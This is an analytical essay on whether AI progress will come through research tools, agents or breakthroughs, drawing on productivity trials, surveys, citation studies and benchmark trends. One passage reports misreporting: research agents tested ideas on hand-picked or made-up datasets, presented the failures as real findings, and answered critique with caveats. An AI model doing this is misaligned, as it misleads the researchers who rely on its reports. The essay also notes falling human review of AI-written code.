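Many readers of Drexler's 2019 report on AI services pictured separate systems, each developed for one job. Foundation models make this picture less plausible, because developers can adapt one general model to many jobs with a little extra training. Training a new system from scratch for every task is wasteful if one model has already learned most of what the tasks have in common.

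Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and a separate system for each costs $100 million. Automating them all costs $100 billion, and half that money automates half the tasks. If a general model instead costs $20 billion and can be adapted to any task for $1 million, no task is automated until the $20 billion has been spent, after which another $1 billion automates all 1,000. These figures are invented, and in practice the change is less abrupt because each generation of general models is useful for more tasks than the one before. Still, many skills can arrive at about the same time, even if no single agent is in charge of them.

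Because the initial cost is high, only a few companies can build the best general models. A small company can adapt one of them and have the best product in its field, but it depends on a supplier that could raise the price, refuse access or start a competing service. Many services that seem separate may also share weaknesses because they come from the same model.

Drexler wrote before this was obvious, and part of his account has held up. Large models are expensive to run, so companies have good reason to compress them into smaller ones for jobs like translation that don't need all of a large model's abilities. We could therefore still end up with many specialised services, most of them made from a few general models. AlphaEvolve fits Drexler's description quite well, since it does a bounded job by combining a proposer, a scorer and a database.

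### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool's owner can also make it less limited so that it can act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act for themselves. One of his reasons is that having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a company that removes this step can undercut one that keeps it.

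How much time the company saves by removing human approval depends on how long the other steps take. If an experiment takes an hour and a person needs ten minutes to approve the next one, removing the person saves about 14% of the time. If the system takes one second to produce a proposal, removing a ten-minute check makes the process about 600 times faster. AlphaEvolve would hardly be possible if a person had to approve each of its thousands of changes.

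Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next experiment can look for what it doesn't know, while one that only learns from the data it receives may get thousands of examples of what it already knows. An agent can also learn which calculations are worth doing. On this view, people who want the best possible adviser will end up building an agent.

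Gwern's argument is convincing for work that is fast and easy to check, but less so where a mistake could do serious harm. At Google, engineers decided what AlphaEvolve should work on, and experts confirmed some of its results before anyone used them. Davis doesn't think AlphaEvolve is an agent, because it doesn't do anything in the world. An agent can also remain narrow, as AlphaGo did. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect more autonomy than more generality, although a system that has to deal with unexpected problems on its own will usually need some generality too.

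### General models with one outstanding skill

A general model can gain one very valuable skill long before others, so its owner doesn't have to wait until it is good at everything. The o3 model reached a gold-medal score in programming while it still played chess like an amateur. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) similarly argues that the case for concentrating on a scenario where AI changes little until a sudden intelligence explosion is weak, because systems well short of AGI already seem close to being able to transform the economy or the way people make decisions.

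An owner can also restrict a general model to one job. A company could give it only a program to improve and a scorer, with no internet access. The model would keep its broad knowledge but could do only a narrow range of things. This is enough for much of the research-tool route, which only requires that the tool be very good at the relevant work.

But the owner, or someone who stole the model, could usually remove such a restriction. A chess engine can't write propaganda even if its owner gives it internet access, whereas a general model that finds software flaws may also be able to plan an attack and write messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords. This breadth makes the direct-control route easier for the owner, who would otherwise need other people or systems for those steps. It also makes the owner less likely to be the only one with the skill, because a rival building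 a general model for different purposes may acquire it too.

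## How much coding and research assistants have sped up AI development

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's general Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. But the research-tool route depends on how much sooner the next model arrives, which is much harder to measure than the share of code Claude writes. Most of the evidence is therefore about smaller things, such as a single task, a programmer's working speed, a company's output or one research project.

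### Speed on a single task

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. The faster version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

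Anthropic ran this test on its own models, and it warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1% when it worked on code that Google's engineers had already tuned. Comparing models over time is more informative, because every model starts from the same program. In less than a year, Claude went from a slightly smaller speed-up than a person achieves in a working day to a far larger one.

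Even a large speedup on a real task has little overall effect if the task takes up little of the week. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week making code run faster. If a tool lets the researcher do that task three times as fast, the week's work goes 1.07 times as fast overall. Doing the task 52 times as fast raises that figure only to 1.11.

The test also suits AI unusually well because the goal is fixed and a computer can check each attempt. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still solve few complex debugging problems.

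### Trials with experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tested whether AI tools save time in ordinary programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

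The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

Random assignment is important because programmers otherwise use AI on the tasks that suit it, so comparing those tasks with their others would overstate the benefit. But the trial had only 16 people, which made its estimate imprecise, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The tools also date from early 2025, and the programmers knew their code so well that they may have had little to gain from help. The finding that is still most relevant is that they misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, because many later figures are also people's own estimates.

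METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers took part again and needed 18% less time with AI, while the 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR doesn't trust these results and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. When METR surveyed its participants, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't easily say how long a task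 had taken.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total by 16%, from 110 hours to 92, but if the programmer leaves the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured effect is zero.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to benefit most. Few of the tasks in the experiment therefore seem to have had dramatic gains, but we can't conclude anything from this about the tasks that programmers kept out of it.

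### People's own estimates

In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and PhD students, how AI had changed their work by early 2026. The median respondent reported completing tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

Both answers can be right. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it in an hour instead of two days is about 16 times faster, but the project gains little if the dashboard wasn't important. Without AI, the researcher would probably have spent the two days on something else.

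Even the lower estimates may be too high. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may contain too many enthusiasts.

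Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

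Some of this extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it wouldn't have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

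### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). By April 2026, active programmers were each submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

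That is 2.09 times as many, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when people started and grew as they used the tools more.

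Two other methods, which compare programmers only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI, estimated gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. But the programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target of this kind gives them a reason to. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was much larger in code the company had started since 2022 (44%) than in older code (12%), which may help explain why METR's programmers, who worked on mature projects, did so badly in early 2025.

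The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per programmer rose by a factor of only 1.7. It was therefore spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each pull request, though the tool still cost far less than hiring another engineer.

The company also had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, but code can become harder to understand and maintain even if nobody has to undo it.

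AI developers show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covers, at least 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without these traces, and the review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with them. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among the contributors who seemed to automate most, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

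Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck at the company too. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes, and Anthropic estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A laboratory can therefore relieve this bottleneck with more AI, but fewer people may then understand its systems.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Tools that suggest how to complete a piece of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a project, by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with a programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

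The gains from AI were much smaller by the time they reached users. MIT Sloan reports that programmers who used AI started 50% more projects and released 30% more software than those who didn't. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work still needed between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the dispute about computing power, even a higher elasticity of 0.5 was low enough to stop the software loop almost at once.

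To see how strong this effect is, suppose that coding and all the other work on a product have equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (0.5/C³ + 0.5/H³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of coding and H the amount of other work, both relative to their earlier levels. If C rises to 2.8 and H doesn't change, output rises by 24%. If C became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

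The lack of extra app use probably matters little for an AI laboratory. People have limited time for apps, but a laboratory can use a better research tool as soon as it builds one. The gap between code and releases is more relevant, because someone has to decide what to build and whether it works, and AI research has similar steps. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

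### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could make research decisions as well as write code. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for chips. It had full access to the web but couldn't look up the answer, because the original paper wasn't public. The researchers who wrote that paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work.

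The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but ruled them out after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented the failures as real findings.

The agents also managed their time badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and often pointed out the same problems the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the results they already had.

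The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

AI-written papers have sometimes passed blind review, in which the reviewers don't know who wrote them. Of three AI-written papers that developers submitted to a workshop in 2025, one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues don't think this is good evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers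 and mention only those that are accepted.

Anthropic had a much better result on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents worked about ten times as many hours, at roughly $22 an hour.

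The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. An agent with a score to aim at can tell whether its latest idea was an improvement, as AlphaEvolve can. The agents in the NeurIPS projects had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they failed at this.

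Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real work when a researcher was about to go off course, and asked various Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated the best available model's answer above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But these moments were selected because the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

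In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Every category of research activity at the company had increased since the start of the year, according to OpenAI data reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

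OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the rejected papers, because the questions behind those papers were not well-defined tasks and had taken their authors months.

### The pace of a whole laboratory

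Researchers' time is only one of the things that a laboratory pays for. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company divides its budget well, this share also shows roughly how much its research depends on labour, so that 1% more labour produces about a third of 1% more research. If everyone became four times as productive and the share stayed the same, research effort would rise by a factor of

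4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59.

A twofold gain, as in the more optimistic answers to METR's survey, would give a factor of 1.26, while a fourfold gain would give 1.59. Suppose software improves 1.59 times as fast and the number of chips grows as before. If software and chips each account for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. By this rough calculation, a laboratory could correctly measure a 52-fold gain on one task and a fourfold gain for each researcher while its overall pace rose by only 30%.

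The same adjustment makes the feedback loop look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the capabilities index makes research 9% more productive, which is already below the 15% the loop needs to sustain itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. But they got 9% by applying the fourfold gain to research as a whole. If the gain applies only to labour, and labour's share is a third, the estimate falls to about 3%.

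The feedback loop between AI tools and AI research may have strengthened since the period these figures cover. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably finds this work valuable, since it uses so many chips for it. But to grow 100-fold, the share must have started at 1% or less, and we don't know how much the extra computing has contributed to research.

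Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never developed good judgement. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while choosing a direction is less than a tenth of the work. If choosing a direction took 5% of the time and AI made the rest instantaneous, research would be 20 times faster. But experiments still have to run on a limited number of chips, and an agent with poor judgement will waste some of that computing time. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI's improvements to algorithms may soon run into diminishing returns once it has found the easy ones.

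If research tools were already having a large effect, AI should be improving faster than before. Anthropic thinks it is, and cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That fits an acceleration, but AI companies have also been adding chips and staff very quickly, which could explain it.

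Anthropic's examples don't show that coding agents sped up AI progress. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, even though that was when Claude took over much of Anthropic's coding. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and progress in the second year might have been even slower without the agents.

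Even if the loop did sustain itself, it might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that make it useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so an AI company could have a system that keeps improving at optimising code, and probably at mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while its other abilities improve slowly for lack of suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might not stay narrow, because a system optimising only its benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use.

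## How unevenly AI innovations are distributed in size

The breakthrough route depends on an unusually large innovation, which Hanson thinks is rare. An algorithm that learned from very few examples and kept learning during use would be one. Researchers have looked for evidence in citation counts, the history of technology, experiments on language models and benchmark scores. None of these directly measures how far ahead one discovery would put whoever made it.

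### Citations

In 2018 Hanson suggested comparing how concentrated citations are in different fields. Large advances usually attract more citations than small ones, so if progress in machine learning depends unusually heavily on a few large advances, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson expected that citations in machine learning are not unusually concentrated.

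He had some evidence from other sciences. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) divided each paper's citations by the average for its field. Averages differ widely between fields, but after this step each field's distribution had almost the same shape. The distributions were close to lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve, and the variance of that curve was about 1.3.

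With this variance, the most cited 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations, and the top 10% receive about 44%. It isn't clear whether that counts as lumpy. Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that it is "not that lumpy" because the top papers get a relatively small fraction of the total (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). The wiki page *Lumpiness* objects that such distributions already include a few very large values, so a fast takeoff might not need anything more unusual. Hanson's test could show that machine learning resembles other fields, but it wouldn't show that those fields lack breakthroughs.

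The claim that all fields share one distribution is also too strong. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested it on a large scale and found that many fields are fairly similar, with quite a few exceptions. According to *Science of science* (2022), Radicchi and Castellano later made the curves match in nearly all fields by also raising the citation counts to a power estimated from the data. But raising lognormal counts to a power changes their spread, so fields that need different powers are not equally lumpy. The differences seem to be moderate. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) gives standard deviations of 1 to 1.2 for various journals, fields and institutions, which would mean that the top 1% of papers receive between 9% and 13% of citations.

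Citations may also reflect an advance's rank more than its size. Suppose the best result in one field is 100 times as valuable as the next best, but only slightly more valuable in another field. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most and the next one somewhat less, the citation curves will look the same. Hanson thought of this objection himself but considered it unlikely. It could happen, though, because researchers find papers through the references in other papers, so a paper that already has many citations tends to attract more, whatever its value. Hanson accepted in the interview that lumpiness might vary between fields in some more fundamental way that citations don't show, and he has suggested that data on the value of patents would be a more direct measure.

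The studies by Radicchi and by Waltman also appeared before deep learning became dominant in AI research in the 2010s, so they can't show whether recent machine learning is an exception.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks at performance instead of citations. The group collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*) and examined 38 trends in areas such as bridges, explosives and chess programs.

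AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it counts as at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

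Ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. On average, such jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. That supports Hanson's view that most progress comes in smaller steps, especially since AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

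The size of a jump depends heavily on what people expected. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years ahead. But the size of warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. If Christiano is right that AI progress will be hyperbolic, a sudden rise might look like a breakthrough to someone who expected exponential growth but like ordinary progress to him.

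Several of the jumps happened when gradual progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster year after year, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until it could fly about 1,600 miles. When two pilots did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles by watching the speed of rockets, because a missile must be very fast to cross an ocean.

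*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* interprets the AI Impacts results as confirming that jumps usually happen where basic physical facts make them likely. This fits nuclear weapons, which release a new kind of energy, but not the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War. It fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests such a gun had been possible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building because it was inaccurate and its shells were small. She also found that the trends in basic physics weren't especially prone to jumps.

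Jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years of progress, including less certain jumps, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but apparently not a jump in cost-effectiveness. These results somewhat support Christiano's argument that the things people work hardest to improve tend to improve smoothly.

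On the other hand, progress was often faster after a jump. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A breakthrough might therefore matter more for the later progress it makes possible than for its immediate effect.

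Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend covered just two years.

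However, ten years is a very demanding standard for AI today. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a discovery worth two years of that growth would be like having 25 times as many chips. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate jump, but it could put a company a long way ahead. The absence of century-long jumps in AI therefore doesn't rule out an innovation that gives one project a decisive lead.

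### The sources of progress in language models

A more direct method is to break a modern language model down into its individual innovations and measure how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues (2024) treat progress in training methods as a smooth trend, in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. They estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible for this gain.

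The researchers took a small transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to perform equally well. Most components had improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together, all the tested changes, including the move to transformers, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. An AI tool that finds ten improvements of 10% each may likewise produce much less than the 2.6-fold gain calculated by multiplying them.

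Small improvements therefore couldn't explain most of the 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues next compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, in models of several sizes. The advantage of transformers grew with the amount of computing power. If an LSTM needs C arithmetic operations to reach some level of performance, a transformer needs

C / f(C),

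and f(C) gets larger as C does. Their figures imply that f(C) grows roughly as C^0.35, so a training run with ten times as much computing power makes the transformer's advantage about 2.2 times as large.

When the results are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more in larger runs, added a factor of 3.7. All the other innovations included added a combined factor of only about 2.6. The total improvement is about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings in efficiency, more than ten of which came from the first two changes.

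This is good evidence that innovation in language models has been lumpy. When AI Impacts asked Hanson what could change his view of intelligence, he mentioned examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and the transformer seems to be one. This also shows how a lumpy innovation can produce a smooth trend. The computing power used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, which made their advantage over an LSTM grow by about 63% a year without any new discovery. Comparing the same models with an ordinary modern transformer would have shown no growth.

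The result depends on a very long extrapolation, from curves that start at about 10¹⁶ operations to a 2023 estimate at more than a million times as many. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers. The two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in how the designs scale is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than that of Ho and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues left out, though they cite work by Whitfill suggesting that Ho and colleagues' estimate is about ten times too high.

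At the scale of 2017, a modern transformer would have been about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, which is equivalent to about three years of growth in computing budgets. A company that had kept such a design secret might have gained a considerable lead. But the Google researchers who invented the transformer published it, and it didn't put one company permanently ahead.

A similar discovery could have a more sudden effect now, because companies already have far more chips. If a new design followed the same curve and were eight times as efficient in a small test, it would be more than 900 times as efficient in a run a million times larger. The company that found it could get most of this advantage in its next training run, whereas the transformer's advantage grew over several years as people built larger computers. Researchers could also miss such a design, because it would look like a modest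 improvement in a small test. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would differ because he expects it to need very little computing power.

The same result weakens the case for the research-tool route if the number of chips stays constant. Forecasts of a software loop often start from past growth in software efficiency. If much of that growth came from using the same few methods in larger runs, it would stop when the runs stopped growing, and AI tools would have to find new methods just to maintain the old rate.

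### Steady growth in general capability

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues end in 2023, before developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, compared with about 6 points a year for earlier models.

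The reasoning models also started above the old trend, by about 4.7 points on the day OpenAI released the first ones. That gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, which is a tiny jump by AI Impacts' measure. If the rise continues at more than twice the old rate, it will soon add much more than this initial jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same jump and faster trend on three of its four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

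Reasoning models look more like a new direction in which many people could make improvements than like one secret discovery. They more than doubled the rate of progress, so people who expect breakthroughs can point to them as evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as using about ten times the computing power for training. But Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including how long models spent on each answer and how much developers trained them by trial and error. Other companies also had reasoning models within months.

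Even the date of the change is uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI also warned that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a single break in the trend.

Since then, a straight line has fitted the index well, but some accelerating curves also fit the data well. We might expect such a curve if AI tools were speeding up AI research more and more. A point on the index isn't a fixed amount of ability or research, so 14 points in 2026 may represent more progress than 14 in 2024. Public models may not show the latest changes. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR used figures that included unreleased models to estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

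### Sudden rises on a single test

Progress on a single benchmark can look very different. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5% in spring 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September.

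Opus 5 scored only 6.6 points above Opus 4.6 on the Epoch index. Anthropic released the two models five and a half months apart, and on the trend of 14 points a year we would expect a gain of about 6.5 points. Epoch AI later gave Astra 167 points, close to the 165 expected for its release date. General capability therefore rose at its usual pace while the score on one test improved hugely.

A standard model of test results shows how this can happen. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that a system of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

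1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Take a test on which every question has a difficulty of 163 and a is 0.5 (both invented), and suppose ability rises by seven points every six months. A system at 150 would score 0.15%. Six months later the score would be about 5%, then 62%, and then 98%. Ability rises steadily throughout, but almost all of the visible improvement happens within a year.

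Tests that require a system to get many steps right have a similar effect. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in 90%.

The software around a model can also matter a great deal. Astra scored 63%, but on the same day it scored 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation let it use features that OpenAI had designed for managing long sessions. OpenAI describes similar features in its coding tool, Codex. Earlier models had to compress a long session into summaries and could lose details, such as why an attempted fix had failed, while Astra can keep notes and search what happened earlier. The extra 37 percentage points therefore came from a better way of using the same model. That may be a valuable innovation, but it doesn't mean Astra became much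 more intelligent.

There are dozens of benchmarks, so people can usually find one where scores have recently risen sharply. Like the trends AI Impacts chose, the most striking examples aren't a fair sample.

### Results that would distinguish the routes

A large jump across many unrelated tasks at one company would be much better evidence for the breakthrough route. On Epoch AI's trend, the best model would score about 170 points on 1 January 2027 (90% range 166 to 176). A model that scored 184 then would be a full year ahead of the trend. If its developer had used no more chips than its competitors, and experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues showed that most of the gain came from one new method, then many small improvements would be unlikely to explain the jump.

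Under the research-tool route, we would instead expect the trend to get steeper as companies use AI for more of their research, by more than their additional chips and staff can explain. Most of the gain would probably come from many separate improvements. A steady 14 points a year is little evidence for this route, though it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view.

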